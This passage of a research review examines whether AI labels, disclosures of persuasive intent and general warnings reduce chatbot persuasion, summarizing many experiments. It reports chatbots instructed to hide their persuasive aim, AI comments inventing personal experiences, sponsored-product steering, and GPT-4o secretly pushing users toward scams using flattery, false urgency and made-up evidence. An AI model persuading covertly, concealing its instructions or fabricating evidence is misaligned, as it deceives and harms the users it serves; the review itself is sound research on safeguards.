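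The comparison with the human expert is less certain. The AI label did worse by 1.04 points, with an interval from −2.89 to +0.80. When the researchers excluded people who had doubted the stated authorship, the gap grew to 1.82 points and was close to statistically significant. People may well slightly prefer human experts, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

The labels did change who people thought had written the message. Without a label, 39 percent thought a human had written it, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With a label, 92 percent accepted the stated authorship. That is a high estimate, because it includes anyone who had not questioned the authorship until the researchers asked, and some of these people may not have paid attention to the label.

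Older participants were an exception to the general result, responding about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues tested five characteristics and found an effect only for age, which was barely significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The finding is worth following up, but it is not yet a good reason to think that labels protect older people.

A more important limitation is that both labels included the word "expert". Real disclosure notices seldom call the AI an expert, and the word could have reassured participants and offset any suspicion of "AI". The participants were also fairly used to the technology, with 39 percent using chatbots at least once a week when they took part in July 2024.

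### Conversations with a supposed human

A chatbot is very different from a fixed message because people can reply to it. Much of the evidence about labels in conversation comes from studies that use the method of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The model summarised the theory, and participants rated how confident they were that the summary was true. The model then argued against the theory, addressing their evidence, and participants rated the same summary again.

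Their confidence fell by about 20 percent, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect lasted at least two months, according to Reason. Many psychologists had expected such beliefs to resist evidence because they meet emotional needs. Costello and his colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were not compelling enough or did not address each believer's own reasons.

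These participants knew they were talking to an AI, so they may have been persuaded partly because the machine seemed neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. About half had named a conspiracy theory, and the rest had named another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. GPT-4o argued with everyone for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a human-like style.

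Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models account for the data. It favoured a model that left out label and style by more than 500,000 to one. This is strong evidence for the simpler model, but because the comparison tests several possible effects together, it does not establish how large the label's own effect could be.

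The word "expert" could also describe an AI. Of the people who thought they were talking to an expert, 45 percent later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result stayed the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. More people dropped out of the expert condition than the AI condition (47.5 percent against 42.7 percent), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

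If a chatbot persuades equally well whether or not it is described as an AI, disclosure won't deter people from using it to spread falsehoods. But it also means that a health service can tell patients they are talking to an AI without making the advice less effective.

### When people argue less with a machine

Disclosure may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued for the opposite of whatever they had said. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to another participant.

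The difference was visible in what they typed. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino explains the effect as follows:

1. People think an AI is harder to persuade than a person. In pilot studies, many said that it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded.
2. Part of the satisfaction of arguing is the chance of changing the other side's mind. With an AI that chance seems remote, so people let its points pass.
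3. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for their original view. Those who don't bother have less to set against the AI's case, and so they move further.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the conditions it depends on. When they either told people that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, people argued with the AI more and its advantage over a supposed human shrank. When they replaced the conversation with a message that people could not answer, the AI lost its advantage. These results are much better evidence than asking people afterwards why they changed their minds. But Tomaino gives only the direction of these effects, not their size, so they don't show how much protection people lose by learning that they are talking to a machine.

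The results suggest that telling people the chatbot can change its mind could work as a safeguard. But this would usually be a lie, because a chatbot instructed to argue for one side will normally keep doing so whatever the user says. Encouraging users to try to win the argument would be more honest.

### When a supposed human persuades more

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) also expected people to be more open to an AI than to a human, but found the opposite. Their 554 British and American participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Following Costello's method, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the theory for three rounds. They told one group that they were talking to an AI, and another that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist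 or a social worker in training. They supported the human story with delays, spelling mistakes and "office hours". A control group chatted with the model about the fire service.

Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 7 points in the group given the AI label and by about 13 in the group given the human label, and rose by less than 1 in the control group. The difference between the two drops was 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). With the AI label, 12% of people went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with 18% with the human label, but that difference was not statistically significant.

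The gap depends partly on whom the researchers counted. They removed and replaced 87 people in the human group who doubted that their partner was human, but did not screen the AI group in a similar way. People who see through a cover story may also be harder to persuade in general, so removing them could make the human label look more effective than it was. In the extreme case that none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would reduce the human group's average fall from 13 points to about 9, not much more than the AI group's 7. Ballot and colleagues found that the excluded people were similar to the others in starting beliefs, age and education, but none of these measures how suspicious someone is.

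Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and as more of a threat to their freedom and self-image. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference in persuasion. But the researchers asked about it after the conversation, so people may have rated the AI as biased because it had failed to convince them. The model also wrote to both groups in the same human-like and rather less polite style, which may have seemed odd from a machine and made it less persuasive. This explanation is less likely because Boissin's team found no sign that style altered the effect of the label.

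### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from whom people thought they were talking to. Tomaino's study compared an AI with another participant, who might plausibly be won over. Boissin's compared it with an expert, and Ballot's with someone learning to talk to the public about difficult subjects. An expert who is there to correct a mistake may seem no easier to persuade than a machine, so people may have equally little reason to argue with either. This would fit Boissin's finding that participants used about as many argumentative connecting words with the AI as with the expert. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying the type of human within one experiment.

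The topic probably matters as well. Someone who distrusts vaccines has much more reason to ask who is behind an argument than someone discussing morning exercise, who has little at stake. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are especially wary of AI on health, and that attitudes to chatbots may have become more suspicious since the earlier study. Either could explain why their result differs from Boissin's, but the studies differ in both topic and date, so we can't tell which matters more.

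The experiments also measured resistance differently. Tomaino's counted signs of disagreement in what people typed, which misses objections they kept to themselves. In Ballot's, people reported whether they had found themselves looking for flaws. The AI group reported slightly more counterarguing, but the difference between the labels wasn't significant. So people may object to an AI as often as to a human but say so less. That would weaken Tomaino's explanation, unless typing an objection strengthens a view more than thinking it does.

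Broader evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, though AI was less effective at changing people's intentions. The meta-analysis was published in 2023, so most of these experiments probably involved much simpler systems than current chatbots. An average close to zero could also hide opposite effects in different tasks.

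### Why a label may change so little

Disclosure could be ineffective on well-known products because people already know they are using an AI. Someone who opens ChatGPT for help with an essay learns nothing from a notice saying so. This does not explain the experiments, though. Fewer than a third of Gallegos's unlabelled readers thought an AI had written the message, so the label gave most readers new information and still had no measurable effect.

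More likely, the arguments account for most of the persuasion. A statistic about college sports revenue is equally good evidence for paying athletes whether a person or an AI cites it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up to the conspiracy experiments, 584 people whose belief had fallen explained what had persuaded them. They overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. People are not always right about why they changed their minds, so these answers are only suggestive. But they fit the contest in which Hackenburg and colleagues limited the chatbots' speed and message length, which removed their advantage over elite debaters. That result suggests the advantage came from how much the chatbots could say.

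If this explanation is right, a label should matter more when the credibility of the content depends on its source, as it does with images. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone took it there. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Readers of a headline also have to trust that somebody has checked the story. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found among 4,976 British and American participants that the label made headlines seem less accurate and reduced people's willingness to share them. A label can also make people doubt information that they should believe, since these effects appeared even when the headlines were true or a human had written them, because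 people assumed that an AI had done everything.

Labels seem to have less effect on written arguments when the arguments are strong. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but that strong arguments partly offset this. By contrast, Gallegos and colleagues detected no effect of labels in their experiment, which deliberately used only factual messages, though they expect labels to have more effect on AI writing that imitates personal appeals.

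Some AI comments on r/ChangeMyView relied on invented experiences, such as the story of a former surrogate mother. A reader who knew that a language model had written that story would also know it was false. Disclosing that the commenter was an AI would have removed most of the persuasive force of these comments, even if it had made little difference to those that argued from public facts. Disclosure may therefore protect people from false testimony much better than from misleading statistics.

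Tomaino's explanation suggests instead that a label could have two effects that cancel out, because it might make people trust the AI less but also make them less inclined to argue with it. Some people do dismiss an AI because it is a machine. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from the original conspiracy experiment in which participants treated the chatbot as naive. One complained that it "can't distinguish nuance" and believed whatever anyone had written down. If others defer to an AI because they think it knows everything, an average effect near zero could include both reactions. To find out, an experiment would have to measure trust and arguing separately in the same people.

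People also can't tell from the word "AI" what a system is for. The same label applies to an assistant meant to answer accurately and to one instructed to win votes, so it gives people little reason to be more careful with one than the other. Information about a chatbot's leanings can have more effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warnings of political bias made people harder to persuade and less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr included a plain AI label in an experiment on disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade. Disclosing that intent is closer to what people would need to know before agreeing to be persuaded.

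## Telling people that the chatbot is trying to persuade them

Intent disclosure means telling people that a chatbot is trying to change their mind, and about what. An AI label doesn't include this information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether adding it helps people resist.

### One chatbot and three kinds of notice

In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that was supposedly working for a campaign. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and a prompt that had proved very persuasive in Hackenburg and his colleagues' *Science* experiments. Its instructions were to act as a canvasser, lead with facts the person was unlikely to know, and never say that its goal was to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which chatbots had previously changed people's views substantially,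 so that there would be an effect for a disclosure to reduce.

Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100, chatted for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group saw an ordinary chat window with no notice. Another first saw a card for at least ten seconds. The card showed the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and said that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". A banner repeated this throughout the chat.

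The remaining group saw the same badge and statement, but their card also contained:

- a highlighted warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", with the position it would argue for
- a sentence saying that it had instructions not to admit this during the conversation
- the first part of those instructions, word for word
- a note that it would use facts, data and expert opinions to persuade them

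Their banner also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments to the notice.

| Notice | Average rise in support | Participants who typed an explicit disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

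The AI label made practically no difference. Adjusted for starting views, its effect on persuasion was 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to +2.08), well inside the 3.7-point margin that the researchers had set in advance. This is easy to explain, because 98 percent of the people who saw no label said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies. The statistical model pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, which makes such agreement more likely, but the result still suggests that a few unusual topics were not responsible for the effect.

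The disclosure appears to have roughly halved the chatbot's effect, but the experiment had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation, so some of the 12.6 points may have come from people reconsidering their answers. Regression to the mean should matter little, because the chatbot argued for a fixed position whatever people thought at first, and average starting support was close to 50.

### What people did with the information

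The disclosure seems to have made people argue more. They reported 0.49 points more counterarguing on a scale from 1 to 7, and the share who openly disagreed in the chat doubled. They wrote 3.4 messages on average, compared with 3.0 in the group with no notice, so they were not rushing to finish. Their awareness of being persuaded rose by 0.71 points, the largest change relative to how much answers varied.

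Anger rose by a statistically insignificant 0.13 points and stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. These people mostly seem to have listened and looked for flaws rather than angrily refusing to listen, which would have been a sign of reactance.

People who opposed the policy at the start counterargued more and were slightly angrier than those who supported it. The disclosure did not significantly change either difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not run the same test for attitude change, so it remains unclear whether the disclosure protected opponents and supporters equally well.

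Participants who saw the intent disclosure also thought worse of the campaign. On a 7-point scale, they rated its methods 0.34 points less acceptable and were 0.35 points more willing to see it penalised. The plain AI label had neither effect. A campaign that voluntarily discloses that it is trying to persuade people could therefore lose both persuasive power and goodwill, which gives it a good reason not to disclose unless every campaign has to.

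The conversation also seemed more manipulative to people who had read the disclosure. This doesn't fit easily with the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because disclosure makes the influence less hidden. The likely explanation is that readers learned from the card both that the chatbot wanted to change their minds and that it would not admit it. A card for a chatbot that was open about its goal would omit the second point and might well produce less resistance. The experiment can't confirm this, because it tested the stated goal, the quoted instructions and the warning about concealment only together.

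Some of the apparent resistance could also be self-presentation. People who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their minds may not like to report that it succeeded. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because they also disagreed more in the transcripts, before they gave their final ratings. But they could have been trying to appear unpersuaded then too, and the researchers did not follow up with them weeks later.

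Resisting persuasion doesn't necessarily mean judging better. An automated fact-check rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the disclosure mostly reduced the influence of true statements. It can still be reasonable to discount true statements from a chatbot that is arguing for one side, because it has probably left something out. Similarly, a juror who hears only the prosecution should give its evidence less weight than if she had heard both sides, even if every witness is honest. But nobody measured whether people discounted the chatbot's claims by the right amount.

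### A warning about chatbots in general

An operator who wants to manipulate people is unlikely to publish its chatbot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning that requires no knowledge of the particular chatbot. The warning told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

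In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined their answers to four questions about housing with their choice of whether to give $100 to a group that fights gentrification or one that promotes denser development. The warning reduced movement towards the chatbot's side by 1.81 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

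In the second, 1,216 Americans talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, on subjects such as the minimum wage, the death penalty and military support for Israel. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (95% confidence interval from a reduction of 6.51 to an increase of 0.04). A specific warning, shown to some participants, added that this AI had instructions to persuade them to agree, or disagree, with the question. It reduced attitude change by 3.50 points, which was just significant.

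Naming the direction therefore brought no detectable gain, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit, or even harm. The reported test result implies a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way on the difference between the two warnings, about as large as the effect of either warning. If naming the direction makes no difference, the obvious explanation is that people can tell which side a chatbot is on as soon as it starts arguing.

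The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69, so a large loss of trust is unlikely. That is encouraging, because a warning that worked by making people distrust every chatbot would also put them off good advice.

### Whether the warning really halved persuasion

Orchinik and Rand report that, across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 percent (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). They also report that the warnings reduced it by 2.06 points, which is only 24 percent of the 8.42 points that people moved without a warning. Both percentages come from the same data, so the gap between them needs explaining.

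The researchers did not divide one overall average by the other. They divided the experiments into smaller comparisons, two in the housing experiment (facts and emotions) and 30 in the other (15 questions with two warnings each). In each comparison they calculated:

percentage reduction = (change without a warning − change with a warning) ÷ change without a warning × 100

They then pooled the 32 percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. An average of percentages can differ greatly from a ratio of averages when the starting amounts are unequal.

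In a hypothetical example, a chatbot moves people by 4 points in one study and 12 in another, and a warning halves the effect in both, removing 2 points and 6. If the first study is much larger and less noisy, a pooled estimate in points might give it 90 percent of the weight, making the warning's average effect 2.4 points. But when results differ as much as 4 and 12 do, the usual methods treat the studies as examples of different situations and weight them more equally, so the average movement without a warning would be about 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 would make it look as if the warning removed 30 percent of the effect, although it removed half in both studies.

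Something similar probably happened here. The pooled effect of 2.06 points is close to the 1.81 from the housing experiment, which was larger and used a steadier five-part measure. The confidence interval for the 8.42 runs from 0.50 to 16.34, which is very wide for more than 3,000 participants and suggests that people moved much further in one experiment than in the other. So 24 percent is not a good estimate of how much of the persuasion the warnings removed.

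The 48.1 percent figure has a different weakness. The second experiment split 1,216 people across 15 questions and three conditions, about 27 per group, so chance could easily shift a group's average by several points. Suppose that on each of two questions, people really move by 10 points without a warning and 6 with one, a reduction of 40 percent. If the unwarned groups happen to move by 14 and 6 points, while both warned groups move by 6, the measured reductions are 57 percent and zero.

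These errors would cancel out if both questions counted equally in points, but they don't when the results are converted to percentages, because dividing by 14 makes an estimate look much more precise than dividing by 6. If each group's average has a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 4 points, the usual formula gives the first question about nine times the weight of the second. The pooled reduction is then about 52 percent when the true reduction is 40 percent. When chance raises an unwarned group's average, it both inflates the reduction and gives that reduction more weight.

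Nothing published proves that this happened, but a discrepancy in the pooled results suggests it may have. The pooled reduction was about three standard errors from zero when measured in points, but more than eight when measured as a percentage. A change of units should not normally strengthen the evidence that much, although percentages can legitimately give a clearer answer if warnings remove a similar proportion of the effect on every topic.

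The 8.42 points are also a poor measure of persuasion. The chatbot argued against people's initial views, except that its side was chosen at random for those who began between 40 and 60. Regression to the mean therefore looks like persuasion, and the study had no group without a persuasive conversation that could be used to estimate its size. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound because they were randomly assigned, so regression to the mean would affect both groups in the same way.

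This problem makes the warnings seem to have removed a smaller share of the persuasion than they did. If 3 of the 8.42 points were drift, only 5.42 would be persuasion, and a reduction of 2.06 points would be 38 percent of that. The weighting problem probably makes the share look larger than it was. The experiments give good evidence that the general warning removed a few points of attitude change. It may have halved persuasion, but a reduction of a third would fit the results about as well.

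### Warnings that blunt good advice, and warnings that do little

Both teams used political questions on which reasonable people disagree. When one answer is better supported, a warning could leave people more mistaken. The experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison gives an idea of how much more. In it, ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans against economic misconceptions, such as the supposed benefits of rent control.

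Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, among people who first read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their party's views and that the head of OpenAI had ties to the other party. The share who abandoned the misconception altogether was 34.4 percent without the warning and 22.1 percent with it. In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, as participants in the British experiment did after the intent disclosure. This vigilance may explain why the chatbot was less able to correct them.

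DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested an even-handed caution that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as final authorities. It had no detectable effect. The general warning that worked in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was hardly more specific, but it mentioned motives and manipulation. People may pay more attention to a warning that someone might be using a machine to influence them than to a warning that it makes mistakes. This is only a reasonable guess, because the two studies also differed in topics and chatbots.

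A chatbot can still persuade people who have been told its motives. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), Americans who regularly read e-books chose one from a large catalogue with a chatbot's help. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books as sponsored and told the chatbot to promote them. Without any notice, 61.2 percent of people chose a sponsored book. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and labelled each of these "Sponsored", 55.5 percent still did.

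The difference was not statistically significant, although a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points would fit the data. The two groups were also in separate experiments a few weeks apart, which weakens the comparison. About 20 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance, so the warning removed only about a seventh of the chatbot's apparent influence, much less than the intent disclosure removed on political issues.

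One reason may be that shoppers had no opinion to defend, unlike supporters of the death penalty, who can think of replies to a case against it. Someone looking for a novel has little to say when a chatbot praises one and is lukewarm about another. Most of the steering was this subtle. An analysis of the conversations found that the tactics most closely linked to choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the alternatives and describing them flatly. A label on the sponsored book doesn't alert shoppers to flat descriptions of the other books.

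The warning also failed to inform people fully. After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. The researchers then explained that the study was about AI persuasion, identified the sponsored books and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, and by just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels as among those who had not. People can therefore read an accurate notice without understanding what is happening to them, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the notice as a basis for consent.

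### What happens after the first notice

Participants in the political experiments saw one warning and had one conversation. A person who uses chatbots every day might see the same warning hundreds of times, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that its effect may weaken as people get used to it. Only 79 percent of their participants remembered the intent disclosure afterwards, even though it was new to them and came with a ten-second delay. If the disclosure worked only on those who remembered it, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

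The researchers did not question people again later, so it is also unknown whether a warning's benefit lasts. Days after resisting an argument, people may remember its statistics but forget the warning, or they may still remember the objections they thought of.

Dishonest disclosures are a harder problem. A campaign could say that its chatbot will "present the facts about housing", which might be true but would still hide its purpose. It could also name a modest goal and pursue a larger one. People who trust such a notice might lower their guard and end up worse off than with no notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The disclosure in their experiment was true and quoted the real instructions, so it represents the best case.

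A general warning is less affected by this problem because a school, a browser or a public agency could give it without the operator's cooperation. But it would also apply to honest chatbots. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI, but people can keep trusting chatbots in general and still argue more with the one they are using. The study leaves open whether the warning would also reduce persuasion that helps people, such as advice to get a vaccine.

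### Being told is different from being asked

Everyone in these experiments had consented to take part in a study, but not necessarily to let the chatbot change their mind about a particular policy. People in the intent-disclosure group learned of the chatbot's aim only when the card appeared. The card described what was about to happen and, after ten seconds, offered a button to continue, but it did not ask for permission. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and Orchinik and Rand at least three exchanges.

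People could leave by closing the survey. Of the 1,025 who reached a card in the British experiment, five left while it was on the screen, one with the AI label and four with the intent disclosure. Another ten left before the chat began, four who had seen the label and six who had seen the disclosure. In the second American experiment, 7.9 percent of people without a warning did not finish, compared with 10.3 percent after the general warning and 11.6 percent after the specific one. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the last came close. These figures are weak evidence of how many people would decline a real persuader, because leaving meant abandoning a paid survey they had already started.

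These experiments therefore test awareness, not consent. People who know what a chatbot is doing can prepare objections, but they still hear the argument. The option to refuse would let them avoid it, even if they aren't good at arguing. This would be especially useful to people who are tired, upset or unfamiliar with the subject, who may recognize the influence when warned but still be unable to resist it.

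There is some indirect evidence on whether people would choose to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain a description of a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The campaign offered a conversation with either a human or an AI chatbot, meant either to inform or to persuade them.

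Average willingness to take part was 3.58 out of 7 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain, slightly below the middle of the scale. Telling people that the aim was persuasion lowered willingness by 0.23 points in Britain and by a statistically insignificant 0.18 in the United States. Whether the partner was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either country. The figures imply that in Britain, disclosing the persuasive aim lowered willingness by about 0.43 points when the partner was a human campaigner, but by only 0.03 when it was a chatbot.

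Yet people disliked the idea. In both countries, persuasive intent raised the perceived threat to their freedom by around 0.8 points, and both persuasive intent and the use of AI made them more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. So a notice might make people uneasy without leading many of them to refuse. Or, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest, willingness may have had little room to fall because few people were keen to begin with. People were also answering about an imagined conversation, and they often act differently when a real one takes up their time.

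People do turn down real conversations, often by ignoring the invitation, as nearly everyone did when Chen and colleagues advertised a paid chat with a chatbot. But scrolling past an advertisement is different from considering a clear request and refusing it.

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues was closer to ordinary use because participants chose what to discuss with their assistant and could avoid politics. The researchers told them in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, but not which assistant would argue with them or about what. Users whose assistant had secret instructions to argue about basic income were somewhat more likely to say it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case.

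During the eight weeks, however, they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Velez and colleagues paid all participants for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay. Leaving is also a weak substitute for refusing, because the assistant may already have made its case several times by then.

None of these studies clearly told people a chatbot's purpose and then let them freely accept or decline. An experiment could do this by telling two groups what the chatbot will argue, then starting the conversation with one group and asking the other for permission first. People in the second group would receive the same payment if they said no, and could stop at any point if they said yes.

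The analysis would have to include the people who refused. Suppose (again with invented figures) that everyone who is merely told has the conversation and moves by 6 points on average. Of those who are asked, 40 percent agree and move by 9 points on average, while the rest decline and don't move. The average movement across everyone asked is then 3.6 points, so asking has reduced the chatbot's total influence. An analysis of only the conversations would compare 9 points with 6 and suggest that asking permission makes people easier to persuade.

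The 9 points would still have two possible explanations. People who agree to hear an argument may be more open-minded than those who refuse, and would perhaps have moved just as far without being asked. Alternatively, being asked may have made them less defensive, as reactance theory predicts. Researchers could test this by asking everyone how willing they would be to have such a conversation, well before assigning them to groups, and then comparing equally willing people across the groups. If asking does make people less defensive, a persuader would have a selfish reason to ask for permission, and the people who gave it might need the warning most.

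## How people hold out against misleading AI advice

Unlike attitude ratings, questions with a correct answer can separate good judgement from stubbornness, because someone with good judgement will reject bad advice and accept good advice.

### A quiz with a prize for accuracy

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts of future events. About a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest discussed each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could earn money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the wrong answer.

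Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Nobody told them that it would try to mislead them about half the time, so they knew much less than the people in the British political experiment who read the instructions given to the chatbot. They had a reason to be careful, because the 50 most accurate of the 708 people with a partner won £10 each. They weren't allowed to look anything up.

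| Partner | Argued for | Quiz takers followed the partner | Quiz takers answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Claude | Correct answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Human | Correct answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |

(The last two columns don't match exactly because nobody knew the outcomes of the forecasts during the quiz. The researchers scored compliance on those questions against a recent trend, and accuracy against what eventually happened.)

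Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, and its advantage was larger for the wrong one. But the 45.7 percent overstates how often it misled people, because many of them would have answered wrongly anyway. People working alone got 29.8 percent of the questions wrong, and Claude's bad advice added about 15 percentage points to that.

The same figures suggest that people's own knowledge gave them some protection, because they gave up right answers less readily than wrong ones. Claude's bad advice led them to miss about one in five of the questions they would have got right alone (15.1 points out of 70.2), while its good advice led them to correct about two in five of the answers they would have got wrong (12.2 out of 29.8). These are rough estimates, because the figures are net and don't show how many people moved in the opposite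 direction.

Quiz takers also became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 percentage points higher than with human persuaders. This lead shrank by about a point with each further question, while the humans stayed equally persuasive throughout. In a later analysis, the decline appeared only when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent after people had confidently rejected one of its wrong arguments. No such drop appeared with human persuaders, which suggests that the decline wasn't simply due to people who reject bad arguments being harder to persuade in general.

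In a follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3. DeepSeek's good advice raised people's accuracy by 8.3 points, and its bad advice lowered it by 17.5. It was better at misleading people than the human persuaders in the original experiment, but no better at helping them. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the follow-up had no human persuaders. The researchers note that when people already get 70 percent right, accuracy has more room to fall than to rise.

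Claude's advantage seems to come partly from sounding certain. It used more words like "absolutely" and "definitely" than the humans did, and this statistically accounted for some of its lead. DeepSeek used such words even more often and was less persuasive overall, so certainty can't be the whole explanation. People also tend to argue back less against a machine, which may have contributed, since 91 percent of Claude's partners recognised that it was an AI.

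### Advisers with a hidden aim

The quiz takers had at least heard that their partner might be unhelpful. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people no such hint and presented the experiment as a study of personalised AI help with decisions. Half the participants made financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and half chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend.

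Each of the three scenarios offered one good option and three harmful ones. Among the financial options, for example, one resembled a scam, one exceeded the stated budget and one had a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated all four options out of 10, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the chatbot:

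- a neutral agent, with instructions to serve the user's interests
- an agent with a hidden aim, which had secret instructions to steer the user towards one particular harmful option
- an agent with the same hidden aim and a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt trips, false urgency and made-up evidence

| Decision and agent | Good option, before → after | Target option, before → after | Harmful shifts |
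|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 6.22 → 7.22 | 5.53 → 5.74 | 28.3% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 6.41 → 5.81 | 5.54 → 7.04 | 61.4% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 6.49 → 5.15 | 5.89 → 7.55 | 59.6% |
| Emotional, neutral | 7.22 → 8.25 | 6.11 → 5.82 | 12.8% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 6.88 → 6.71 | 5.75 → 7.19 | 42.3% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 7.39 → 7.11 | 5.99 → 6.61 | 41.5% |

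The target is the harmful option that the manipulative agents promoted. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 62.3 percent for the hidden aim and 35.8 for the neutral agent, but its main text and detailed tables agree on those shown here.)

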